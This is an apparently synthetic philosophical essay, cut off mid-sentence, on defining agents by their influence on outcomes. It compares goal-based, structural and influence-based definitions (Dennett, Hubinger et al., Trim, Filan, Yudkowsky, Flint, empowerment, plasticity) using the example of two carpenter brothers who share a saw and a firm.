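# Defining agents by their influence on outcomes, and the problem of agents that overlap or contain one another

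## Three ways to define an agent

In ordinary speech, an agent is something that acts, but philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists use the word in different senses. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed its use in artificial intelligence (AI) and found no accepted definition. OpenAI describes agents by the tasks they accomplish for a user, Anthropic by whether a language model directs its own process. The question of what counts as an agent is older than AI and also arises for cells, animals, committees and companies. One group of answers defines an agent by the difference it makes to what happens. These definitions are appealing, but they have difficulty with agents that consist of other agents or share parts with them.

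Tristan Trim, who writes about AI risk, gives the example of two carpenters. They are brothers who share one saw and together own a firm that makes furniture. Each man also fills a role at work, where most of the rest of his life does not matter. The two men are surely agents, and perhaps the firm is too, since it owes money, holds contracts and turns planks into tables. Trim would count each role separately from the man who fills it. Hardly anyone would count the saw by itself, but a carpenter cannot cut wood without one, so it is tempting to say that the agent at the workbench is the man plus the saw. The same saw would then be part of two agents at once.

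It is also unclear what each of them wants. Suppose the elder brother would like to retire and the younger is sick of tables and would rather make chairs, but the firm has taken orders for forty tables and has a loan it can repay only by selling them. In *Tristan's Projects*, Trim describes an employee who contributes to an organisation that is working to put him out of a job. So if the firm wants anything, it may not be what the brothers want. All these answers depend on whether we define an agent by its goals, its internal structure or its influence.

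### Goals

The best-known definition by goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and trace the machine's electrical states using the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could also take the design stance, which means assuming that the machine works as its makers intended and following the program through. Finally, the player could take the intentional stance and assume that the computer has information about the board, has the goal of winning, and will pick the most rational move. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become so complex that only the intentional stance gave a human opponent much hope.

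A decade later, Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that to have beliefs and desires is just to be something that this kind of prediction works on. The predictor treats the thing as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has come across, and what it ought to want. The prediction is that it will do whatever would further those wants if those beliefs were true. For example, the elder brother watched the timber lorry unload, so he believes there is oak in the yard. He wants the tables finished, so he will be sawing oak tomorrow. The method also works on the firm, which will predictably chase a late payment whichever brother writes the letter.

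This definition looks far too easy to satisfy, and Dennett raised the objection himself. One can say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it does stay there. He replied that everyone already knew the lectern would not move and had made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance added no predictive power. Whether it adds any may, however, depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body. They would have no use for beliefs and desires, so it seems to follow that to them people are no more believers than a thermostat is. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. Countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords all amount to ordering 500 shares of General Motors and have the same effect on the market, but only someone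 who sees them as orders can see what they have in common. He held that how well the stance predicts is a matter of fact, although anyone may choose whether to adopt it. This is firmer than his position in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

Some philosophers want a firmer definition than Dennett's. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many readers to find Dennett "too interpretivist", and proposes to treat the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. The amendment seems sensible, but it requires a separate account of what predictive success is evidence of. List answers that beliefs are representations of how things are and desires are representations of how things should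 become (or rankings of such states), so the definition now depends partly on what is inside the system.

### Internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an unusually precise definition of this sort, although it defines an "optimizer" rather than an agent. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching; its designer did that beforehand. The paper also observes that one can credit any object with an objective that its behaviour perfectly achieves, such as behaving like a bottle cap. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, which he handles by asking whether the description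 helps anyone to predict, while Hubinger and colleagues look for an internal search.

Other structural definitions are stricter or looser than this one. AI researchers distinguish deliberative designs, which reason over an internal model of the environment, from reactive ones, which only match conditions to responses. Lassiter and Bent trace this distinction back several decades. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word "agent" for systems that assign values to possible outcomes and select the action with the best expected result, and deliberately leaves thermostats and cells aside.

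One reason to define agents by their internal workings is that behaviour misleads, as Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems that behave alike may work in quite different ways. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) adds that predicting what a system will do is different from explaining the mechanism that started the act. Kagan and colleagues therefore propose, as a necessary condition for agency, that the rules by which an agent turns inputs into responses must themselves change as a result of its own past activity, so a memory that feeds into fixed rules is not enough.

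Their handling of the thermostat, however, suggests that a system's structure can be hard to identify. They place the ordinary on/off thermostat among memoryless systems, where an observer who knows the rule can recover the input from the output, apart from some noise. But an observer who sees that the heater is on can't tell whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15. They also place the "bang-bang" thermostat one class higher, although "bang-bang" is just the engineers' name for on/off control. Their conclusion that a thermostat is not an agent still holds, because neither class qualifies.

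With the brothers' firm, it is unclear even where to look for internal search. Suppose the brothers compare timber quotes at the kitchen table. The firm could be searching among plans, or two people could be searching on its behalf. A definition that requires internal search cannot classify the firm until this is decided, and it provides no way to decide.

### Influence

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) notes that agency colloquially means the ability to take actions or affect outcomes. Definitions by influence focus on the ability to affect outcomes. Trim defines an *outcome influencing system* (OIS) as any system that uses its capabilities to move events towards outcomes it prefers, and in a comment on *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyber Egregores* he includes plants, animals and viruses. Other definitions of this kind leave out preferences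 or add conditions.

In List's account of control, my intention to vote "yes" causes my arm to go up if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and if it would go up again given the same intention in similar circumstances. Influence definitions apply the same sort of test to a whole system and a result in the world.

One reason to define agents by their influence is that it doesn't require looking inside the system. Somebody who wants to know whether the elder brother matters to the firm can send him on holiday and see whether the number of tables it makes changes. This is an advantage only over structural definitions, since Dennett's method doesn't require looking inside either. But Dennett has to assume that the system is more or less rational, which is more than the influence definition requires. A muddled carpenter whose next move nobody can predict may still determine whether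 the tables get made.

Defining agents by their influence on outcomes also covers a broad range of cases. A cell, a person, a firm and a machine can each make a difference to what happens, and one can compare them in that respect without first settling which of them have minds. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie observes that philosophers have mostly modelled agency on intentional human action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms.

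Something can also be dangerous without weighing plans; a virus harms people this way. Chan and colleagues mention predictive algorithms that can end up changing their users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. The people affected have reason to care about this whether or not anything inside the algorithm represents the change as a goal.

I find—

and Hubinger and colleagues supply the reason—that this argument cuts both ways. They imagine a system trained to reach the doors of mazes in which every door happens to be red. It may have learned to go to doors, or to go to red things, and in those mazes its influence is the same in either case. Put it among blue doors and red furniture and the difference matters a good deal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the general form of the worry: the pursuit of a goal can go badly wrong in conditions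 that the designers did not anticipate. An influence definition can take account of this only by including what the system would do in settings it has not yet met, which calls for many more experiments than one holiday.

### The basic terms

An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, described at a chosen level of detail. "A table is ready on Friday" is an outcome, and "an oak table with the younger brother's dovetailed drawer is ready on Friday" is a narrower one. If the elder brother could have made a table alone, the younger affects only whether the narrower outcome occurs. *Influence* is the difference a system makes, or could make, to which outcome occurs. The words "or could make" cover cases like the unlucky poker player. Each definition makes this idea of influence precise in a different way.

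The difference a system makes depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which we compare its presence or action. The elder brother's influence looks large if we compare the workshop as it is with the same workshop and an empty bench, but it may shrink to almost nothing if we compare it with a workshop where a competent hired hand has taken his place.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside to see what changes. In the causal models that Kenton and colleagues use, the experimenter replaces the rule that normally determines a variable with another rule, which in the simplest case sets it to a constant. Suppose the firm finishes few tables in weeks when the saw lies idle. The tables may need the saw, or timber may not have arrived in those weeks. Locking the saw away while the firm has plenty of timber would distinguish these explanations more reliably than observation could.

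An agent's *boundary* divides the world into the agent and its environment. The standard textbook of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which Chan and colleagues quote, counts everything outside the agent as environment, but this doesn't settle whether the saw is part of the elder brother or part of his environment. If the saw is inside his boundary, cutting wood is one of his own abilities. If it is outside, he can cut wood only in an environment that contains a saw. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* points out that if an agent's boundary exists only because another agent drew it, that other agent needs a boundary too, which leads to a regress.

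A *composite agent* is an agent that contains other agents. If the firm is an agent, it is a composite one, and each brother is a *sub-agent*, an agent that is part of a larger agent. Two agents *overlap* if they share a part but neither contains the other. The brothers overlap if each one's boundary includes the saw, and leaving the saw outside both boundaries removes that overlap.

### Two tests

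A definition of an agent should include people and exclude lecterns. The danger for influence definitions is that they include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a very broad sense agency is "virtually everywhere", because whatever enters into causal relations acts on something. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water, but nobody wants to call it an agent. A thermostat is a poorer test because Dennett accepts it as a marginal case while Kagan and colleagues exclude it, and a definition should not fail merely for agreeing with one of them.

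A definition should also give an answer when agents contain or overlap one another. Dennett allows that one pattern in behaviour does not exclude another, so on his view both the brother and the firm can qualify as agents, but this gives no rule for counting them. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries blur when systems sit inside larger systems, and they classify a system by the most complex processing found anywhere in it. A workshop with a man in it therefore ranks as high as the man, as does any other system that contains him. Influence seems more promising, since one can remove a part and see what changes, but the losses from removing each part can add up to more than the total output. Removing the saw stops all the cutting, and removing either brother stops his share of it, so crediting the saw and each brother with what is lost counts the same wood more than once.

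## Influence as making an outcome more likely

Under the most permissive definition, a system influences an outcome if it makes that outcome more likely. Trim bases his concept of an outcome influencing system (OIS) on this idea, but he also gives each system capabilities, preferences and a substrate, which is his word for the part of the world the system consists of.

### Trim's proposal

Trim breaks capability down into skill, access to resources and versatility. Skill is how well the system performs a task, and versatility is how many tasks it can perform. Resources matter because, as in the example of the brothers' saw, a carpenter who knows how to use a saw can't cut wood without one. In another comment Trim lists knowledge in place of versatility, so the breakdown isn't settled. He is firmer about leaving out intelligence, because he thinks people waste time arguing over what the word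 means and that its common meanings don't cover the social and economic forces that have transformed the surface of the Earth.

Every OIS also has what Trim calls a preference encoding, which is where and in what form its preferences exist. In a thermostat, this is the position of the temperature knob, which the designer kept separate from the parts that do the heating. People, organisations and neural networks have no such separate setting. Trim hopes that researchers can infer their preferences statistically from behaviour, and perhaps find a network's preferences by studying its internal workings, but he presents this as a research programme, not a working method. In the brothers' firm, the encoding might be the order book, the partnership agreement or the brothers' habits, and Trim's definition doesn't specify which.

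A plant's substrate is biochemical, and a computer program's is digital. A meme has a "memetic" substrate, spread across the minds of the people who carry it. The firm's substrate is "sociotechnical", since it consists of people and their tools and paperwork. Trim regards this list as incomplete. The same part of reality can belong to several systems at once, and he expects OISs to overlap densely.

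For the name, he chose "outcome" over "consequence" because probability theory already uses it and he would like to give the idea a mathematical basis. He chose "influence" over "steering" because "steering" suggested too much competence. If one brother is trying to sell the workshop, the other is trying to enlarge it, and neither can overrule the other, both influence the firm but neither steers it. He chose "system" over "process" because he wanted a word that covers a physical thing and the actions open to it, as well as the actions it takes.

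Trim's proposal is unfinished, and he has made it mostly in comments on internet forums. He says he is its only contributor. He is looking for collaborators, or for people who can find enough flaws to make the idea worth abandoning, and he has wondered whether he is too taken with it. Readers have shown little enthusiasm. One told him that if the term were going to catch on, other people would already be using it, and that an improvised phrase worked as well. Trim replied that improvised phrases cause the confusion. Another reader pointed out that many of these systems, such as thermostats, are perfectly safe, so it wasn't clear that a general theory would help with the few dangerous ones. Trim hopes that lessons from the well-understood cases will apply to the others, but he admits he hasn't got far with classifying them.

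### The bottle cap

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to distinguish optimizers from the things optimizers design. The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan uses it to argue against the view that a system optimizes for something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. On this view, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, because only the cap's designer did any optimizing.

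His second case is his own liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is far higher because of it. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do to raise the balance much further if the rest of his body keeps working as it does. Yet nobody believes that livers optimize for money. One reader suggested calling such a thing the product of an optimizer for that result instead. Filan replied that his liver would then be the product of something that optimizes his income, which is no better. He wanted a definition that someone could check against a program's code without running the program. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, still treats the definition as a core research problem.

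Trim accepts that the bottle cap isn't an optimizer. He counts it as an OIS anyway, because it makes the water much more likely to stay in the bottle, and someone who cares about the water should care about that. He allows that "in some sense" the cap wants the water in, though its capabilities are about as narrow as possible, since it can't put itself back on after coming off. Trim finds it a little frustrating that his definition is so general, but he would rather include too much at first and sort the cases later. He also argues that something designed well enough for a dangerous job is still dangerous even if it "isn't actually an optimizer", as with a land mine, which doesn't search through plans.

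I think he is right about that, but "more likely" is incomplete until we add "than what". Trim gives no formula. The simplest one is

influence on an outcome = (probability of the outcome with the system) − (probability of the outcome in the baseline).

Suppose the water is still in the bottle after a month with probability 0.99 if the cap is on and 0.05 if the bottle is open. The cap's influence is the difference, 0.94. If the alternative is instead a cork, which also keeps the water in with probability 0.99, the same cap has zero influence. If the alternative is a cap with a hole in it, which keeps the water in with probability 0.40, the intact cap's influence is 0.59.

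Which of these baselines is right depends on the decision being made. A bottler deciding whether to seal the bottles should compare the cap with an open neck, while one choosing between suppliers should compare it with the cork. So a definition that doesn't specify the baseline can't determine how much influence anything has.

The problem is worse when a better substitute is ready to take over. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines that he is playing Go, thinking hard and playing well. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. If Filan would win with probability 0.80 and Shin with probability 0.99 (my figures), then Filan's influence on winning is −0.19. By this measure, he makes his side less likely to win, even though he chooses every move in order to win.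 One reader objected that if Filan wanted only for his side to win, he ought to let Shin play, so perhaps his goal was to win by himself. But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and the same reader conceded that mistaken agents are hard for this approach to handle.

The elder brother is in the same position if a faster carpenter is waiting for his job.

### Sorting what the net catches

By this formula, nearly everything has influence, including the rock that blocks a pipe. The saw has influence, even apart from either carpenter, because it makes a table more likely to be ready on Friday. Almost anything else has influence too if the outcome is described narrowly enough. For example, the colour of the bottle's cap doesn't affect the water, but it strongly affects whether there is a bottle with a blue top on the table. Readers have raised the general worry with Trim, and one wondered whether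 a term that applies to so many kinds of thing starts to lose its meaning.

Trim's plan to sort OISs by capability afterwards is the best reply available to the objection that the definition covers too much. Every physical object has a mass, but mass is still a useful concept because we can weigh and compare objects. If we could measure capability in the same way, it wouldn't matter much that a bottle cap is an OIS, because its capability would be very low.

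There is no such scale. Trim makes the point himself with two systems, one with the capabilities {A, B} and the other with {A, C}. Say that A is sawing planks, B is keeping accounts and C is cutting dovetails, and that the elder brother has the first set and the younger brother the second. An apprentice who can only saw is less capable than either brother, because each of them can saw and do something else. Someone who could do all three would be more capable than either. But the brothers can't be ranked against each other, since each can do something the other can't. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked, a partial order.

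To rank the brothers, we would have to decide how much each task is worth. If we give bookkeeping three points and dovetailing two, the elder ranks higher, but if the firm hires an accountant, we might well reverse the weights. Replacing the sets with degrees of skill doesn't help, because one brother can still be better at bookkeeping and the other at dovetailing. Trim knows of no accepted measure, although he thinks people have a rough sense of what a sensible one would be.

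The gap is larger than the example suggests. Even the carpenter and the bottle cap are unranked unless we count a cap among the carpenter's resources, because the cap can keep a litre of water from evaporating for a year and he can't do that with his bare hands. The gap also limits Trim's claim about risk. Trim holds that the more capable a system is, the more precisely its preferences must match what is good for people before it counts as safe. Without a further measure, we can apply this only to pairs of systems in which one can do everything the other can.

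### Where the preferences come from

Defining agents by their influence is attractive partly because it doesn't require knowing the system's goals. Trim's definition includes preferences, so it seems to reintroduce goals.

If every effect revealed a preference, the requirement that an OIS have preferences would exclude nothing, since, as Hubinger and colleagues observed, any object perfectly achieves some objective. Because the cap keeps the water in, it would prefer the water to be in. But it would also prefer that a child with weak hands go thirsty and that a piece of plastic become litter, because it makes both more likely. By the same reasoning, the liver would prefer a healthy bank balance.

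Trim needs preferences as well as influence because he means the idea to generalise AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He has to be able to say both that a system is powerful and that its preferences are bad for us. He also claims "preference independence", which means that joining a larger system implies nothing about whether one's own preferences resemble that system's. This claim would make no sense without preferences to compare.

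His thermostat suggests a better answer. When someone turns the knob from 18 degrees to 21, the same sensor, wiring and heater bring the room to a different temperature. So one part of the device determines which outcome it promotes, and we can change that part without changing the device's abilities. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) calls a similar idea retargetability. In its example, a robot moves a vase to a chosen spot, and a tiny change to a few memory registers will make it move the vase somewhere else just as reliably. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the genes in all its cells.

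Used as a test for preferences, this avoids the circularity because it requires intervening on the system, not just listing its effects. The firm passes because, if an order for forty chairs replaces the order for forty tables, the same men with the same saw will make chairs. The cap fails because altering its thread makes it hold water less well but doesn't make it equally good at promoting some other outcome. Trim would therefore have to give up either the test or his claim that the cap is an OIS. I would give up the claim about the cap, although that would probably also mean excluding a land mine with a fixed trigger, and land mines were part of the argument for a broad definition.

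### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a stricter measure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a measure of how much of the space of possibilities each outcome takes up. We take the outcome that occurred and work out what share of the space, p, consists of outcomes that are at least as good. The optimization power is then

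log₂(1/p) bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one achieved, so p is 1/4 and the result scores 2 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* gives a score of 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result, then raises the question of what exactly a million random tries would be.

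For the bottle cap, we rank "water in" above "water out". If we count the two outcomes equally, a full bottle scores 1 bit. If p is instead the probability that the water stays in an open bottle, which was 0.05, a full bottle scores log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. With the cork as the baseline, p is 0.99 and the score is about 0.015 bits. We could also count arrangements of molecules. If there were a thousand molecules, each as likely to be outside as inside, finding them all inside would score 1,000 bits. So the measure still depends on a baseline, through the choice of what to count and how to weight it.

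A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that this choice is the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a good measure should give more credit for getting one in the desert. But to say that tacos are less likely there by default, we must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is roughly what we set out to measure. The ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than the next. The second best of three equally weighted outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The essay tries a version that accounts for these differences, but the scores it gives change when we add a dreadful outcome that has no chance of happening.

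Bits alone don't exclude the cap, but Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that makes talk of optimization unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. He also requires that a guess about a system's preferences make the overall account of what happens shorter. This rules out looking at thirty random coin flips and supposing that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. The cap doesn't count as an optimizer because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description and predicts its behavior just as well. It can still count as an optimized object, as a Toyota Corolla does in Yudkowsky's essay, because it is useful for something that people want.

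Filan concedes that the cap does not meet Yudkowsky's condition for being an optimizer, which is why he needed the liver example as well. But he is uneasy about the condition, because he thinks a program that pursues a goal clumsily should still count as an optimizer even if anyone with the source code could predict it line by line. Yudkowsky accepts that the condition depends on what the observer knows. A powerful enough mind, like Nozick's Martians, could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention what the human wanted.

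One can defend the bits against this complaint because they measure how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, and learning how the optimizer works doesn't change that. But this defence doesn't cover the condition that excludes the bottle cap.

### Returning after a disturbance

Flint's main proposal avoids both the ranking and the comparison with an absent system. He calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The brothers resemble his example of a building site. If they are shut in a workshop with timber, tools, food and an order for a table, and someone sneaks in at night and removes a leg, they will make another in the morning. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because if something knocks it into a new orbit, it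 has no tendency to return to the old one.

Flint considers the bottle cap and rules it out. The system is the bottle, the cap and the water, and the target is all the configurations with the water inside. The system reaches the target only from those same configurations, so the basin is no larger than the target. A molecule of water placed outside the bottle doesn't come back. The capped bottle merely stays as it is, like a rock on a beach. A reader of Filan's essay had imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, devoted to staying on its bottle, and that cap would easily meet Flint's definition.

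I suspect a lid on a container of water, with a spring that snaps it shut whenever someone lifts it, would also count as an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The system returns to a small target from a wide range of starting points if we describe it by the position of the lid, but not if we describe it by the position of the water, because spilt water stays spilt. Flint would probably not mind counting the lid, since he already accepts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system. He treats optimization as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Adding a robot built to get the ball to the bottom would make the system a stronger optimizer, because the ball would also get past a barrier that would have stopped it before.

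Filan thinks Flint's account gives the right answer about the Go player, at least when the opponent is weaker. The opponent's moves are the disturbances, the player keeps bringing the game back towards a win, and it makes no difference who is standing behind him. This account doesn't need a baseline, but we have to choose which disturbances to try. The brothers, for example, can recover from a stolen table leg but probably not from a fire.

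A drawback of this approach is that it doesn't always identify which part of a system does the optimizing. Flint agrees that a man trying to make money, together with the economy around him, is an optimizing system. But he denies that there is any general answer to whether the man's liver is the part that does the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is the part that does the orbiting. Some systems, such as the robot and its vase, divide fairly neatly into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes, while others, such as the tree, don't divide at all. His definition therefore applies to the workshop as a whole, including the timber and the saw. It doesn't settle whether the elder brother is an agent within that workshop or only one of the things it needs to produce tables.

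## Influence as the range of outcomes an agent can choose between

We can also measure influence by comparing the agent's options with one another. Suppose the elder brother can make a table, a chair or a bench, and each choice puts a different piece of furniture in the yard. He then has more influence than a man who can only make tables, and we don't have to imagine the workshop without him to see this.

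In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv turned this idea into a quantity they called *empowerment*, the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later situation. They wanted a general motive for organisms and robots that have no particular task, rather than a definition of agency, and thought keeping one's options open might work. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the motive with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how it would change their lives.

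### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If something can turn out in several ways x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Now take a switch that should turn a lamp on when it is up and off when it is down, but does the opposite one time in ten. Somebody sets it by tossing a fair coin. An observer who can't see the switch has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, while an observer who can see it has only the 0.47 bits that come from the fault. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the *mutual information* between the switch and the lamp. In general, for an action A and a later state S,

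I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action.

Mutual information depends on how often each action occurs. If the brothers tape the switch in the up position, looking at it tells an observer nothing new, and the mutual information drops to zero although the wiring is the same as before. To measure what the wiring allows, we look for the mix of actions that makes the mutual information as large as possible. That maximum is the *channel capacity*, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later situation:

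empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

The faulty switch has a capacity of 0.53 bits, reached by choosing up and down equally often. Capacity also depends on the kind of fault. If the lamp flickers whenever the switch fails, an observer knows which trials to ignore, and the capacity is 0.9 bits. A switch that always does the opposite has a capacity of 1 bit, since anyone who knows about the fault can still choose between light and dark.

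Salge and colleagues define the channel by interventions, so a correlation between actions and later events doesn't count. If the elder brother shuts the workshop windows whenever rain is forecast, shut windows carry a lot of information about rain, but the channel from the windows to the weather has zero capacity.

### Counting the places one can reach

In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A walker in a long corridor who can step left, step right or stay put can be in three places after one step, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The nine possible sequences of two moves lead to only five places, so empowerment over two steps is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the walker starts against a wall, only two places are reachable in one step, which gives 1 bit.

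Klyubin and his colleagues made the same calculation for a maze of ten squares by ten. With five moves, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable squares) at the worst starting squares to 5.52 bits (about 46) at the best. The number of actions doesn't matter by itself. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out that empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same next state.

This measure also works better for Filan's Go player, whose influence on winning came out negative earlier. Suppose he can either play well or play badly enough for Shin to take over. With the same probabilities of winning as before, the capacity of the channel from that choice to the result is about 0.09 bits. It is small because his side will probably win either way. It can't be negative, because it measures how well his choice predicts the result, regardless of which result he prefers. He has far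 more influence over the positions of the stones.

Like any definition by influence, this one depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. In the original version, the later state is whatever the agent's sensors register, so only influence that the agent can perceive counts. One of the early simulations put a box in the middle of an open grid. An agent that could push the box but not perceive it had the same empowerment everywhere, as if there were no box. When the agent could also perceive the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, even though it could still only do the same things.

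Counting only effects the agent notices makes sense for a motive, since an animal can hardly be guided by effects it never notices, but it is awkward in a definition of influence. If the younger brother pours varnish down the drain and kills the fish in a river he never visits, he has influenced the river. Some later versions drop this restriction and let the later state be any chosen feature of the world.

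The measure also depends on the number of steps allowed. In the ten-by-ten maze, a walker with a hundred moves could reach every square from every other, so all squares would score log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, and the measure would no longer distinguish a dead end from a crossroads. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything from everywhere have no reason to prefer one place to another.

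### Motion, schedules and choice

The bottle cap, which Trim counts as an outcome influencing system, has no empowerment. Once it is on the bottle, it can do only one thing, so the channel has a single input and can't carry any information. The same is true of the rock in the pipe.

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, checks this reasoning in small simulated worlds. In one, a system passes through a series of states but has only one action available in each. Its empowerment is zero over one, two and three steps, so a system can be active without having any empowerment.

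Another check uses a schedule, where an outside signal fixes the next state of the world and the agent's actions do nothing, so the agent's capacity is zero. But if the modeller mistakes the signal for the agent's action, the calculation gives 1 bit. This is like crediting the younger brother with control of the street lamps because they come on when he locks up, when both follow the clock. The mistake doesn't show up in the formula's result because the formula takes the list of actions as given. Tsiokos acknowledges that he assumes the list and has no method for discovering it.

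Tsiokos also separates two ideas that the word "agent" combines. *Agenthood* is the existence of a lasting unit that can keep itself going and has an inside, an outside and some means of acting. *Agency* is the difference the unit's choices make once it exists. In his main simulation, a unit moves around a ring and sometimes suffers damage. Acting and repairing damage both use up part of a limited budget. In the standard version, the unit can be sure of staying viable from 64 states, and its median empowerment over two steps is 1.66 bits. When he changes the rules so that the order of the unit's moves no longer matters, the 64 viable states remain but empowerment falls to 1.12 bits, so the unit has lost some agency but no agenthood.

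Taking away the ability to repair leaves no viable states. The reported empowerment is then also zero, but this tells us little, because Tsiokos sets it to zero by convention wherever no viable states exist. The distinction between agenthood and agency is still useful for the brothers' firm. A firm that can pay its rent for years but has only one customer, who dictates every order, might have plenty of agenthood but very little agency.

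### Controls with nobody at them

The brothers' van is at a junction with three roads ahead. Its steering wheel can send it down any of them, so the channel from the wheel to the van's later position has a capacity of log₂ 3 bits. This capacity is a property of the controls, so it is the same whether the younger brother is driving or has left the van with the engine running.

This follows from how empowerment is defined. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, whether or not anybody present can choose in the best of those ways, or at all. Salge and colleagues assume that the controller is free to act, and *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) makes the same assumption. Philippe Capdepuy, who extended empowerment to agents that react as they go along, wrote in his doctoral thesis that "the actual controller of the agent is not considered."

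It also undermines the result for the bottle cap. The cap scored zero because it had only one action, but a cap can be on or off, just as a wheel can be turned left or right. A person's hand moves the object in both cases, so either both objects have several actions or neither does, and the formula doesn't determine which.

One can reply that influence is a potential, just as a glass is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard. That seems right, since the elder brother can still make tables while he is asleep, and a definition that took away his influence every night would be a poor one. But a potential has to belong to something. The sleeping brother will wake up and choose what to make, whereas the van will stay at the junction until someone gets in. The potential to take any of the three roads therefore belongs to the van and driver together, not to the van alone.

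Measuring the influence an agent actually exerts, instead of the influence it could exert, has the opposite problem of understating the influence of predictable agents. Suppose the younger brother always turns left at the junction because the timber yard is on the left. His turns never vary, so they carry no information. This measure gives a high score only to a driver who chooses roads at random, and it gives a careful driver on a regular errand no more influence than the empty van.

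The better repair is to count only the ways of choosing that the system could carry out by itself, and to take the maximum over mixtures of these. The empty van can only stand still, so it scores zero. The younger brother would turn right if the timber yard moved, and go straight on if he were going home, so he keeps his 1.58 bits even though he turns left every day. The cap scores zero again, this time for a good reason. The drawback is that we now need to know something about the chooser, which defining agents by influence was supposed to make unnecessary. We could learn much of what we need by changing the brother's circumstances, for instance by moving the timber yard, but that is a different experiment from turning the wheel.

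### Plasticity

The world also affects the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect as the agent's *plasticity*, the greatest amount of information that its observations can carry into its later actions in any of a chosen set of environments. Because agent and environment keep reacting to each other, ordinary mutual information would mix up the two directions of influence. The paper therefore uses a version of *directed information*, which adds up, step by step, how much information the observations so far provide about the next action beyond what the earlier actions already provided.

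A system has zero plasticity if it does the same thing whatever it observes, or if it runs through a fixed sequence of moves. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. The parked van fails this test because nothing it could observe would make it turn its own wheel.

The "mirror" in the title is an exact equality: the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. This is because the agent's actions are the environment's inputs, and the observations it returns are its outputs. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each player is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, which increases both her empowerment and how much her play can affect Bob's.

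They also prove that the two quantities compete. Over the same stretch of time,

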